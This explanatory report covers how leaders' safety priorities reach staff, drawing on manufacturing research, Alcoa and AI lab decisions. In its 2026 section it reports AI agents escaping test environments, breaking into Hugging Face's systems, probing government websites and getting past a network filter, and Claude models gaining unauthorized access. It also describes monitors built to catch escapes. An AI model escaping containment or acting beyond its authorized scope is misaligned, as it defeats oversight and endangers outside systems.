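Tucker and colleagues based their study on the theory that people learn by watching those with power and status. In this theory, top managers learn from the chief executive how safety ranks against goals such as production speed, and supervisors then learn the organization's priorities from top managers' decisions. The study found that where top managers reported a stronger emphasis on safety from the chief executive, supervisors reported a better safety climate across the organization.

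Supervisors then pass the priority on to their staff. In organizations where supervisors reported a better climate, employees reported more support for safety from supervisors as a group. At the individual level, employees who reported more support from their supervisors had fewer injuries.

Tucker and colleagues asked different people about each level of management. This is an advantage over Zohar and Luria's design, in which workers rated both top management and their own supervisors, so one opinion could influence both ratings. But in Tucker and colleagues' study, the same employees reported both their supervisors' support and their own injuries. The link between the two may therefore partly reflect injuries changing employees' opinions, an effect Beus and colleagues described.

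The sample also limits what the study can show. According to OHS Insider's *Study Shows CEOs Indirectly Influence Safety Culture & Worker Injuries*, most of the organizations had signed a charter in which chief executives publicly pledge to keep improving safety. The sample therefore probably included few chief executives who don't care about safety.

### The larger Saskatchewan survey

*Leading to Safety* (Tucker, 2016) reports on the wider project that produced these data. It describes nearly 13,000 respondents from 102 different organizations in Saskatchewan. The report gives the number of organizations as 145 because it counts some two or three times if they took part in more than one round. The 2016 article used data from the first two rounds, so the report does not independently confirm the article's findings.

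Across the 102 organizations, senior managers' ratings of their chief executive's commitment to safety correlated at .48 with employees' ratings of top management's commitment and at .36 with their ratings of supervisors' commitment. Neither the chief executive's commitment nor anything else Tucker measured was significantly related to minor injuries. The later rounds also covered injuries that led to time off work. In 65 organizations, these injuries correlated at −.33 with the chief executive's commitment, −.54 with top management's and −.47 with supervisors'. Employees supplied both the injury reports and the ratings of top management and supervisors, which may have inflated those two correlations, so the weaker one for chief executives doesn't prove that they matter less.

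Tucker could follow 31 organizations for a year. Those whose chief executives had shown more commitment in the first survey had fewer lost-time injuries in the second (a correlation of −.35), but this result was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. Their employees also reported following safety rules more (.53). These correlations don't adjust for injuries or behavior in the first year, and ratings of top management in the two years were closely correlated (.84), so the results may reflect lasting differences between organizations.

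Tucker's conclusion of "moderate to strong evidence" that top leaders drive safety climate and safety outcomes is too strong. The data are consistent with priorities passing down from the chief executive, but they would look much the same if some employers had more money. A wealthy employer can buy newer equipment and hire enough people, and staff at every level might then credit the managers above them with caring about safety. Influence could also run upward, if capable supervisors persuade executives to take safety more seriously. A better test would follow organizations that replace their chief executive and check whether the views of top managers change first, then those of supervisors, then those of the front line.

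### Charisma

Tucker and Germain (2017), in *New Research*, say that the 2016 findings challenge the "romance of leadership", the common assumption that a charismatic leader can reach the whole workforce directly. Germain, an executive at the compensation board that funded the research, says in HR Reporter's *Safety, from the top* that a leader's strong beliefs about safety don't necessarily reach the front line without follow-up. In the same article, Tucker says the most important lesson is how much chief executives' conversations with their senior team matter.

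The 2016 study did not measure charisma, so it can't rule out a direct effect. The closest evidence is in the Saskatchewan report, where senior managers also rated their chief executive's ethical leadership, such as whether he or she makes fair decisions and sets an example. Across the 102 organizations, these ratings had almost no correlation with employees' ratings of how committed top management (.06) and supervisors (−.07) were to safety.

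Tucker's team did find an indirect relationship between chief executives' ethical ratings and top management's commitment to safety. Chief executives with higher ratings tended to show more commitment to safety, which predicted top management's commitment. Where top managers' performance reviews covered safety, supervisors reported strong commitment from top management even if the chief executive's ethical rating was low. This routine practice may therefore partly make up for a chief executive's ethical shortcomings.

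Research on company performance also suggests that charisma works indirectly. ISHN's *Does CEO charisma improve safety* describes work by Boehm and colleagues, who found little evidence of a direct link between a chief executive's charisma and a firm's performance. They thought charisma could help by affecting the organization's climate and sense of identity. The magazine extends this to safety, which is a reasonable guess, but Boehm and colleagues did not study safety.

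### One instruction at an AI lab

Zohar and Luria suggest that their two levels could extend to a longer chain, in which each layer of management interprets a policy before passing its own priorities to the layer below. In an AI lab, the chain might run from the chief executive to the heads of research and product, then to team leads and engineers. Suppose a new model is being tested for whether it can break into computer networks, and the chief executive tells the senior team, "Do not ship until the evaluation is done."

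The head of product has promised early access to 50 customers. She takes "ship" to mean the public launch, so she lets the early access go ahead. The head of research has to decide what "the evaluation" covers. His testers recently proposed extra tasks after noticing that the model was unusually good at finding passwords, but the original plan didn't include them, so he leaves the extra tasks for the next model. Both could defend their decisions, and the chief executive may not hear about either.

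The team lead hears that the launch is waiting for her team and that the evaluation must be done by Thursday, so an instruction to wait has reached her as a deadline. To meet it, she cuts the model's attempts at each task from 100 to 10. If the model can complete a certain break-in on 2 percent of attempts, this lowers the chance of seeing it succeed at least once from about 87 percent to about 18 percent.

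On Wednesday night, an engineer finds that a software fault has spoiled a third of the runs. He remembers that the lead praised a colleague last month for finishing early and sighed when someone else asked for more time. He marks the spoiled runs as failed break-ins and reports that the evaluation is done. The report goes back up the chain, and the chief executive approves the launch, believing that everyone followed the instruction.

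A different team lead might have strengthened the instruction by insisting on all 100 attempts, adding the password tasks and telling the head of research that Thursday was impossible. Whether her team would do the same next time would depend on how he reacted. Managers can also stop warnings from reaching senior leaders, as some did at NASA.

The chief executive could have prevented some of this by defining the terms. "Ship" could include giving anyone outside the lab access, and "done" could mean that the testers had run every planned attempt and a named person had reviewed the results. But detailed rules work best for routine jobs. Zohar and Luria contrast production-line workers with maintenance workers, who face more varied problems. People who test new AI models are more like maintenance workers, because the next model may have abilities that nobody considered when writing the rules.

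Chief executives therefore need to check what happened to their instructions. Germain recommends that senior leaders visit the workplace, see how people are working and ask managers about what they find. At the lab, the chief executive could ask the testers what planned work they had left out. The head of research, if asked whether the evaluation was finished, would probably just say yes.

### Flat structures and staff-wide messages

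AI labs might shorten this chain by having fewer layers of management or by having the chief executive write to all staff in a company chat channel. Any claim about how well this works is an inference from research on other industries.

A staff-wide message would solve some of the problems in the example. The engineer would see the chief executive's exact words and could quote them when the team lead asked for a result by Thursday. He could also ask in the same channel whether early access counts as shipping, and everyone would see the answer. If the chief executive congratulated a team the following week for launching before finishing its tests, everyone would see that too.

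However, the message would not change who assigns the engineer's work, reviews it and recommends him for promotion. If Zohar and Luria are right about immediate rewards, a lead's sigh could influence the engineer more than a message the chief executive posted two days earlier. Discretion may also persist if a lab removes layers of management, because a manager with 30 direct reports has little time to check their work, so experienced engineers may end up deciding which tests matter.

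Very small organizations may be different, because the top manager may also be the immediate boss. *An updated analysis of safety climate and downstream outcomes*, the study of American fire departments, offers weak evidence for this. In its second survey wave, each extra point for management commitment was associated with 10 percent lower odds of injury in volunteer departments, compared with 2 percent for all departments in the first wave. Volunteer departments in the first wave had about 13 respondents each and career departments about 81, so volunteers may know their chief better. But the reported injuries happened before the survey, and volunteers differ from career firefighters in many other ways. A lab with a dozen staff might work like a volunteer department, but a lab with thousands would still depend on its team leads, even if its chief executive posted often about safety.

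## Sustained executive attention: Alcoa from 1987

Paul O'Neill is the usual example of a chief executive whose concern for safety reached the shop floor of a large company. He ran Alcoa, the American aluminum producer, from 1987 to 1999 and stayed on as chairman until the end of 2000. He attended to injuries almost every working day, and what leaders regularly attend to comes first on Schein's list of embedding mechanisms.

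### The speech and the routine

O'Neill first addressed investors in October 1987, in a hotel ballroom near Wall Street. Alcoa had been performing poorly, and Burkus (2020) writes in *How Paul O'Neill Fought For Safety At Alcoa* that the audience expected a plan to cut overhead and raise the stock price. O'Neill talked about worker safety instead. In the text posted as Speakola's *Paul O'Neill* (2015), he acknowledges that Alcoa's safety record is already better than that of the general workforce and announces a goal of zero injuries. Paulin writes in *Lessons Learned from Alcoa* that when an investor asked about inventories, O'Neill replied that anyone who wanted to understand how Alcoa was doing should look at its safety figures.

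Before O'Neill arrived, Alcoa had tried to improve safety by less personal methods. Bill O'Rourke, who ran its environment, health and safety department three times, described them in Carnegie Council's *The Power of Safety* (2012). The company hired its first safety chief in the 1970s, then issued a policy signed by its top 12 officers, then trained everyone. O'Rourke recalled little improvement after any of these steps. When O'Neill arrived, some employees suspected that he didn't mean what he said about safety either.

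O'Neill asked to be told within 24 hours whenever anyone at Alcoa, anywhere in the world, was hurt too badly to return to work. The plant manager, not the plant's safety manager, had to call and explain who was hurt, why, and what the plant had done about it. At a monthly meeting, O'Neill found that his senior leaders hadn't heard about an incident from the day before, so he had the 24-hour reports sent to them too. The heads of Alcoa's 26 business units also had to phone him personally after each such injury, according to ISHN's *Treasury chief gets blunt about safety* (2001). O'Neill wanted them to ask themselves why they had to make a call they hated.

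These calls let O'Neill give quick feedback, an advantage that Zohar and Luria saw in supervisors. A plant manager could expect a reaction from the top of the company within a day of an injury. O'Rourke tried to reach the office before O'Neill so that he could check the injury database before the phone rang.

The reports were also meant to prevent further injuries. O'Neill said in PSNet's *In Conversation With… Paul H. O'Neill, MPA* (2017) that Alcoa aimed to find the cause of an incident, share it and change practice at every similar plant within four days. Business units covered safety before finance in their quarterly reviews. Safety audits had the same standing as financial ones, so a manager who failed one had to explain why to the board of directors. O'Rourke joked that a manager who failed twice would be replaced.

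O'Neill also gave employees his home phone number and told them to call if a manager did not fix a hazard, which he later described as "making a point to my managers." He said that no one should delay a repair for lack of a budget: "You don't budget for it next year." According to EHS Today (2013), Alcoa's lawyers warned that posting the names of injured employees would invite lawsuits. O'Neill promised to pay any damages himself and later said that no one had sued.

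O'Neill's best-known review of a death concerned an 18-year-old who had been in his job for three weeks. A machine jammed, and he jumped over a waist-high barrier to free it while two supervisors looked on. The equipment released, and a blow to the head killed him. O'Neill told a roomful of executives, "We killed him." He was directing them to their own part in the death, such as what they had taught the two supervisors to tolerate, when an investigation could easily have stopped at the young man's decision to jump the barrier.

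### The injury figures

Alcoa's lost-workday rate counts injuries that keep someone from returning to work, per 200,000 hours worked, or roughly 100 people working for a year. The rate was 1.86 in 1987. EHS Today gives 0.23 for the end of O'Neill's tenure, while O'Neill's own chart, which ISHN described, showed 0.14 for February 2001. Both figures fit the Harvard Gazette's (2002) report of a reduction of about 90 percent.

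The best comparison for US manufacturing as a whole is the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Lost workday cases per 100,000 workers in manufacturing, 1976-97*. The "100,000" in the title is an error, since the bureau's companion table, *Incidence rates for nonfatal occupational injuries and illnesses in manufacturing*, gives the same rates per 100 full-time workers.

| Rate per 100 full-time workers | 1987 | Later | Change |
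|---|---|---|---|
| Alcoa, lost-workday injuries | 1.86 | 0.14 to 0.23 (about 2000) | −88 to −92% |
| US manufacturing, cases with days away from work | 4.2 | 2.4 (1997) | −43% |
| US manufacturing, cases with restricted work only | 1.0 | 2.4 (1997) | +140% |
| US manufacturing, both kinds of case | 5.2 | 4.8 (1997) | −8% |

The first two rows measure roughly the same thing. Alcoa started with less than half the national rate and improved about twice as much in percentage terms, though over a slightly longer period. A later Alcoa press release allows a closer comparison. It reported a rate of 0.121, 85 percent lower than in 1992, which implies a 1992 rate of about 0.8. Alcoa's rate therefore fell by more than half in O'Neill's first five years, while the manufacturing rate for days away fell by about 17 percent.

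Comparing Alcoa with other aluminum producers would be fairer, because a smelter has different hazards from a clothing factory. O'Neill said Alcoa was already in the top 20 percent or so of companies at avoiding injuries when he arrived, and his safety director told him its injury rates were below the industry average. Neither statement includes a figure for the aluminum industry, so Alcoa's lead over its direct competitors is uncertain.

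### The dismissal over the Acuña plant

During O'Neill's tenure, gas overcame workers at a plant in Ciudad Acuña, Mexico, that belonged to Alcoa Fujikura, a subsidiary that made vehicle wiring. O'Neill did not hear of it at the time. O'Rourke recalled that a Benedictine nun stood up at a shareholders' meeting and told O'Neill that Alcoa was hurting people in Mexico. O'Neill denied it, saying he would have known within 24 hours. He then sent a team to investigate and found that the president of the business had suppressed the incident. O'Neill dismissed the president, although he was a friend and ran the company's most profitable unit.

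The accounts differ on the details. O'Rourke spoke of 170 people with carbon monoxide poisoning, whereas Paulin describes three unreported accidents involving carbon monoxide and butane. The San Antonio Current, relaying a *New York Times* report, says a worker from the plant confronted O'Neill at the meeting, and it blames a Mexican executive for the cover-up. The president claimed he had reported the incident. O'Rourke said the president's report read as though the plant had held an open house and some local ambulances had turned up.

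O'Neill explained the decision to the whole company in a memo, which Paulin quotes. He conceded that some might find it "an unduly harsh response for a lapse in communication", but he worried that anything less would suggest that Alcoa's values were open to trade-offs. Other managers could learn that profits would not protect them and that hiding an injury would put their careers at greater risk than the injury itself.

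The lesson seems to have lasted, though not perfectly. About a decade later, under another chief executive, the general manager of an Australian plant told his safety manager not to report all incidents. The safety manager called an anonymous company hotline, and an investigator found 52 unreported incidents, four of them serious enough for the official injury records. Two senior people above the general manager still asked O'Rourke whether they had to fire him. O'Rourke replied that the man had already fired himself and that 60,000 employees were watching to see what they would do. The general manager lost his job.

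Both cases also show a weakness in O'Neill's routine. He relied on managers to report injuries that would embarrass them, and the more he cared about injuries, the more a manager with a bad week had to gain by hiding them. In Mexico the reporting system failed completely, and O'Neill learned the truth from an outsider.

### Testing the story

Wagner, in *Safety Case Study*, calls O'Neill's tenure "the stuff of legend". Much of that legend comes from O'Neill himself, who told it in speeches and interviews, and from O'Rourke, who worked for him and admired him. Charles Duhigg's *The Power of Habit* (2012), which made the story famous, quotes O'Rourke. The posted text of the 1987 speech includes bracketed summaries of investors' questions, so it is probably a reconstruction rather than a transcript. This doesn't make the story false, but repeated retellings of it are not independent evidence.

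Alcoa's injury rate was probably not falling fast before O'Neill arrived. O'Rourke remembered little progress, and the national rate of cases with days away from work barely changed between 1985 and 1990. The national rate fell steeply in the 1990s, and Alcoa's would presumably have fallen somewhat in those years under any competent chief executive.

Part of that national decline came from a change in how companies handled injured workers. Manufacturing had 4.8 total lost-workday cases per 100 workers in both 1976 and 1997, but far more of the later cases involved lighter duties instead of time at home. By 1997 the two kinds of case were equally common, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Workdays lost to injury in manufacturing* (1999). An employer can lower its lost-workday rate by giving a worker with a broken wrist a desk job the next morning. O'Neill accused hospitals of doing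 this, describing nurses with hurt backs who sat at the nurses' desk until they recovered. If Alcoa had relied on this practice, its total rate of recordable injuries should have stayed about the same while lost workdays fell. O'Rourke said that both rates fell, and that the average absence shrank from about five days to less than two, which could mean milder injuries or quicker returns to light work.

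Fear may also have lowered the injury count. ISHN reported that safety experts thought job insecurity in the 1990s discouraged workers from reporting minor injuries, and Alcoa announced 2,900 firings in 1996. But Alcoa's auditors checked injury records, the company counted contractors' injuries with its own, and it applied American recording rules in countries with looser ones, which raised the reported rates there. Hidden injuries could plausibly explain some of the improvement, but they would have to be extremely common to explain most of it.

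A change in the kind of work Alcoa did is harder to rule out. Its workforce grew from 72,000 in 1996 to the 143,000 O'Neill cited for his time there, largely through acquisitions. The Fujikura business alone had 14,000 workers at its plants in Acuña and Piedras Negras by 2002. Assembling wiring is presumably less dangerous than pouring molten metal, so adding these workers would lower the company's average injury rate without making any smelter safer. Acquisitions with poor safety records would have raised it. Separate rates for the plants Alcoa owned throughout the period would settle the question.

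The financial claims are much weaker. O'Neill said that Alcoa's market value rose from $4 billion to $36 billion, and EHS Today gives a rise from $3 billion to $27.5 billion. But Alcoa bought several large companies in these years, including Reynolds Metals, and a company that pays for acquisitions with new shares raises its market value even if its existing shareholders gain nothing. Share prices in general also rose steeply between the October 1987 crash and 2000. The 1996 firings were part of a plan to cut annual costs by $300 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OTHER NEWS* (1996).

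Safety work could still have saved money. Paulin's example is a redesigned pouring system that reduced both burns and metal spills. But O'Neill told his finance staff that he would fire anyone who tried to calculate the savings, because he didn't want employees to see safety as a scheme to cut costs. The threat probably made him more believable, but it also discouraged the analysis that could have supported the later claims about profit. O'Neill was also demanding in areas other than safety. He ordered the controller to close the quarterly books in three days, and Alcoa eventually cut its 108 data centers to four. Good management may have improved both safety and profits without either causing the other.

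O'Neill's attention to injuries did not extend to every harm. Alcoa pleaded guilty to mishandling toxic waste at its plant in Massena, New York, where the state found violations from 1989. O'Neill said the company had a clear environmental policy "which was not followed in this instance", the Los Angeles Times reported in *$7.5-Million Alcoa Pollution Fine*. At Fujikura's Mexican plants, workers complained of poverty wages, and in 2002 the company fired 20 of them during a campaign for an independent union. The company said it fired them for disruption and violence, which the organizers denied.

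Alcoa is good evidence that a chief executive can get a large company to treat one kind of harm as urgent, and fairly good evidence that injuries fell faster as a result. But it is only one company, with no control group, and it offers little evidence that safety pays for itself.

### When leaders cannot count the harm each day

With 72,000 employees, Alcoa's rate of 1.86 lost-workday injuries per 100 workers meant about 1,340 injuries a year, or nearly four a day. Each one let O'Neill ask what had happened and show a manager what he cared about. An AI lab's chief executive who wanted to do the same for the risk that a model helps someone build a weapon might wait years for the first incident.

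Alcoa had a few hazards of this kind. Beryllium fumes can cause lung disease long after a worker breathes them, so a daily injury report would miss the harm as it happened. According to O'Rourke, Alcoa set out to remove beryllium from its alloys on its medical advisers' recommendation, although the law allowed small amounts. In El Campo, Texas, engineers found a carcinogen in the groundwater beside a closed plant that Alcoa had acquired with Reynolds. Finding the source would take six to eight years, and a company lawyer advised doing nothing because any action might look like an admission of liability. The next morning, engineers began taking bottled water door to door to 125 families. O'Rourke told the chief executive afterward. Nobody ever established where the chemical came from, so it is unknown how much harm Alcoa had caused or prevented.

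In both cases the company acted on exposure without waiting for illness. A lab's leader could likewise ask every morning about conditions that make harm more likely, such as hours a model ran without working monitors or dangerous-capability tests that were overdue. The lab can count these daily even when nothing has gone wrong, but choosing which conditions to track is difficult. Alcoa audited molten metal, electrical work, falls and vehicles separately because its records showed that those were hurting the most people. A lab has no such records for catastrophes, so its chief executive could closely track the wrong conditions for years.

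Concealment would also be easier at an AI lab. The workers at Acuña knew they had breathed gas, and someone was able to tell O'Neill so in front of his shareholders. If a research manager leaves a worrying test result out of a report, only a few people on his own team may know. A chief executive who wants to hear about it has to give them a way to call, as O'Neill did with his home number, and treat the first caller well.

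## Compute, staff and time: what AI lab leaders give up for safety

O'Neill's phone calls took little from Alcoa beyond his time and his managers' time. Safety work at an AI lab needs compute (time on the specialized chips that train and run models), engineers, and weeks before a launch, all of which the rest of the company also wants. Chips that are running a safety experiment can't train the next product in the same hours, so giving them to safety is more convincing than a speech. Economists call such an act a costly signal, because someone who did not mean it would not make the sacrifice.

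A launch delay may have little to do with safety, and leaders may make a real sacrifice only because an accident has left them little choice. The significance of a sacrifice depends on what else the lab could have done with the resource, how long it went without it, and whether its leaders acted before or after something went wrong.

### Earnings pressure and injuries

Ordinary companies provide some evidence of what happens to safety when a financial target is close. *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) examined how injury rates at American firms varied with their earnings relative to analysts' forecasts. It focused on firms that met the forecast or beat it by no more than two cents, because those firms are the most likely to have strained to reach it.

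Caskey and Ozel used data on 868 firms from 2002 to 2011, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*. The median injury rate was 4.24 per 100 employees at workplaces whose parent company had narrowly met its earnings forecast, and 3.69 at the others. Caskey and Ozel put the difference at roughly 12 percent in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017).

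Among firms that barely met their earnings forecasts, injuries were higher where output per employee had risen and discretionary spending had fallen. Companies don't report safety spending separately, so Caskey and Ozel could only infer that the cuts included training and oversight. The link between barely meeting forecasts and injuries was weaker where managers have more to lose from an injury: in highly unionized industries, in states where injuries raise a company's insurance costs more, and at firms with many government contracts.

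The study doesn't prove that earnings pressure causes injuries, since firms that barely meet their forecasts may differ from others in other ways. Attention from investors can also improve safety. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* found lower injury rates at firms that more analysts followed, and managers there were more likely to discuss safety on earnings calls. Both results could be true if analysts' scrutiny makes managers more careful in general, but managers who are just short of a forecast are tempted to neglect safety.

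### The Superalignment pledge

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team that would look for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, would lead it. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years.

The team lasted less than a year. Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team never received close to 20 percent, according to six people familiar with its work. It got a much smaller share in the regular budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra chips between budgets, but the sources said senior managers routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati,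 the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. Neither they nor OpenAI responded to Kahn's requests for comment.

One source said nobody had made clear how to calculate the 20 percent of compute OpenAI had promised. Suppose the total was 100 units a year. If OpenAI meant 20 percent in each of the four years, the team's share in the first year would be 20 units. If it meant 5 percent a year, the share would be 5. If it meant to provide most of the compute in the fourth year, the first year's share might be only 1 or 2. In that case, nobody could have shown before the team was gone that OpenAI had broken its promise.

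The pledge may also have covered work outside the Superalignment team, because OpenAI promised the compute to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" and expected many teams to contribute. Kahn's sources described only what the Superalignment team received. Their account of the refused requests is more damaging than the missing percentage, because it describes OpenAI repeatedly putting other uses of its chips ahead of the team's.

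Five sources said the team's trouble getting compute grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, who soon returned. But another said the team had struggled for compute from the start. The sources also said that Sutskever, who never came back to work after the firing, was the only member of the team with enough influence to win arguments over chips. If so, the team's share depended more on his standing with colleagues than on a public promise.

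Leike resigned in May 2024, days after OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure. He wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. Goldman (2024) reported that he ended by urging OpenAI's employees to "act with the gravitas appropriate for what you're doing". OpenAI disbanded his team of about 25 and reassigned its members.

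Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied that they were grateful to Leike and that the company needed to "keep elevating" its safety work. They argued for rigorous testing of models under development and put less weight on theories about controlling future ones. This is a coherent reason to move resources from one kind of safety work to another. In the passages Kahn quotes, they do not address the refused requests. The original pledge gave no amount in chips or dollars that an outsider could have checked.

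OpenAI also lost a senior researcher because of the decision. Within two weeks Leike had joined Anthropic. *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages* (Lazzaro, 2024) called his new role almost identical to his old one and suggested that a demonstrated commitment to safety was starting to help labs recruit. Withholding chips from a safety team can therefore harm a lab too, though the harm may take longer to appear than a missed launch date.

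### Disbanded teams and headcounts

In February 2026 OpenAI disbanded another team with "alignment" in its name. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had moved the team's seven employees elsewhere. Joshua Achiam, who had led the team since 2024, became "chief futurist". The article's writer discloses that his boyfriend works at Anthropic.

The closure of the Mission Alignment team reveals much less about OpenAI's priorities than the end of Superalignment. OpenAI described the team as a support unit that explained the company's stated mission to employees and the public, according to dev.ua's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with delivering the company's mission to the world*. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system as smart as any person, benefits everyone. Closing the team freed seven people and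 probably very little compute. Staff might still have noticed that the company no longer had a team dedicated to its mission.

Counts of safety staff have similar problems. Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) reported the claim that nearly half of the company's AGI safety staff had left by August 2024, but this figure does not account for anyone hired since. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) suggested that the people working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, an estimate she called rough.

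A lab's safety headcount depends on who counts as safety staff. An engineer who stops intruders from stealing a model may belong to a security department, and one who trains a model to refuse dangerous requests may belong to a product team. A lab could therefore raise its safety headcount by renaming jobs. It could also hire many safety researchers but give them too few chips for ambitious work, which is roughly what Leike said had happened to his team. The share of compute given to safety work would be harder to inflate than headcount, provided the lab published a definition of safety work and kept to it.

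### Testing time

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days, according to Obsolete, a newsletter about the AI industry. An OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that the company's safety practices "continue to be really rigorous" and suggested that such descriptions were not very fair. OpenAI also released GPT-4.1 that month without a safety report, saying the model did not need one because it was not a frontier model. But the company had earlier released its Deep Research tool without a safety report, and the report it published weeks later classed the tool as a frontier model.

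Google also had not yet issued a safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which many considered the most capable model on the market, when Obsolete published its article. *Fortune* had reported that the lack of a report broke voluntary commitments Google had made to the White House and at a summit in Seoul.

Shorter testing isn't always worse. A lab can finish sooner by automating tests or running them on more chips, and a minor update may need less testing than a new model. A missing report doesn't prove that the lab skipped the tests either. Comparing the tests a lab planned with those it had finished by launch day would be more informative. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was glad that OpenAI had updated its safety framework in April 2025, but he criticized it for dropping a promise to test versions of its models that had received extra training in risky fields such as bioengineering.

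### Pauses and delays in 2026

The largest known sacrifices came in 2026. In July, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reported on August 18 that OpenAI had responded by pausing some reinforcement learning, a type of training in which a model improves by earning rewards for success at tasks. OpenAI said it had used the time to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. It had already slowed work on its Astra model because of the model's hacking abilities, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on August 7.

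OpenAI stopped more work in September. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after agents probed US government websites. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, then reported that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests.

On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems in three cases during testing. It described its response a month later in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The company stopped some tests and training, according to OODA Loop. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that it also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams. Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said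 his company had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat.

| Lab | What it gave up | For how long | Before or after an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Product work by about 150 engineers, and some new features | From early April, until teams met set security criteria | Before it disclosed its breaches |
| Anthropic | Outside hacking tests of unreleased models | Still paused on August 31 | After |
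| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning | Several weeks, with some still paused on August 31 | After |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks | After |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until August 28 | After |
| OpenAI | An earlier release of Astra | Weeks at most, since Astra was public by September 9 | After the Hugging Face breach, in which Astra played no part |
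| OpenAI | Training of its latest models | From late September, until it is confident in new safeguards | After |
| OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No new date | After earlier incidents, but before the public had the model |
| Meta | The planned launch of a Muse model | Unclear | No known incident |

Most of these steps followed an incident. Leaders who cared little about safety might also pause after a public break-in to protect the company's reputation, so the earlier steps are better evidence of priorities. Gizmodo noted that Anthropic began moving engineers around the time it decided not to release its Mythos model to the public because of cybersecurity concerns. That was almost four months before it disclosed the breaches, although Anadolu Agency reported that the breaches dated back to April. In February, Anthropic had dropped an earlier pledge to pause training, so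 it was not simply following a standing rule when it later paused.

OpenAI did pause training in August, but only briefly and in part. If a lab led its nearest rival by three months, stopping completely for two weeks would use up about 15 percent of the lead. OpenAI continued smaller-scale training, so its chips were not necessarily idle. It restarted its large run on August 28, after putting new safety requirements in place. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, reported that OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra on the same date. This may well have been the same run.

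In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the company's pause and argued that labs should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than judge a pause by its length. By that measure, OpenAI probably restarted too soon. On September 20, according to the Press Trust of India, an agent in a training run got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI noticed and stopped the run, which suggests that its monitoring worked better than its containment.

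Axios also listed recent departures from OpenAI, including Achiam; Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems; and Sandhini Agarwal, who had chaired the internal group that oversaw safety decisions. Even if a lab pauses training, it can still lose the people best placed to judge when to resume.

OpenAI's shift of engineers is harder to measure. Brockman described it at a *New York Times* conference shortly before Anthropic's expected stock market debut. TheWrap reported that OpenAI had redirected 25 percent of its production engineers to security around August, while Business Today reported that it had paused 25 percent of its production engineering projects. These could be quite different amounts of work, since a quarter of the projects might occupy a tenth of the engineers or half of them. The shift also can't be compared with Anthropic's, because Anthropic gave only a number of engineers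 and Brockman gave only a percentage.

Both labs also accepted recurring disruptions to their work. Fortune (2026) described a monitoring system at OpenAI that alerts safety staff within 30 minutes of worrying model activity and automatically pauses the model if they can't resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic built a tool that ends a task when a model appears to be trying to escape its test environment. False alarms will interrupt useful work, and leaders under pressure may want to make the systems less sensitive. Engineers will learn how much their leaders prioritize safety from whether they do so.

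Zuckerberg described the Muse delay while implying that the industry didn't need a general slowdown. A voluntary delay supported his argument, but outsiders don't know how long it lasted or what problem caused it, so they can't tell how much Meta gave up.

OpenAI's delayed stock market listing is also hard to interpret. TheWrap reported that the company had ruled out going public this year, citing safety concerns. Waiting could cost it money from new investors and make it harder for employees to sell their shares. But Nolan had reported in early September that OpenAI's timeline was already slipping toward next year, and the lawsuit over the Hugging Face breach gives the company another reason to wait.

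A listed lab would also face the pressure that Caskey and Ozel studied, because analysts would forecast its quarterly earnings and a three-week delay for testing could push a product's revenue into the next quarter. Unions, insurance premiums or government customers made injuries expensive for the firms in their study. A listed AI lab whose models mainly endanger outsiders might have much less to lose from shortening a test, at least until something went wrong.

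## Targets and fear: Volkswagen and Wells Fargo

Caskey and Ozel could link earnings pressure to injuries, but they couldn't see what managers had told their staff. Prosecutors and investigators have published internal emails and accounts of meetings from the German carmaker Volkswagen (VW) and the American bank Wells Fargo, where pressure to meet a target led to fraud. At both companies, leaders set a target that many employees could not meet honestly, rewarded people for meeting it, and kept it despite objections. At Wells Fargo, this produced widespread misconduct that top executives had not ordered. At VW, senior managers below the board approved the cheating, and what the chief executive knew is still disputed.

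### Volkswagen's diesel engines

In 2006 VW was designing a two-liter diesel engine for the United States, where selling diesel cars was one of its strategic goals. Stricter American limits on nitrogen oxides, a group of air pollutants, would take full effect with the 2007 model year. VW admitted in its January 2017 *Rule 11 Plea Agreement* with the U.S. Department of Justice that the managers in charge had realized they could not design an engine that met the limits and also attracted enough buyers. They had employees write software to cheat the emissions test instead.

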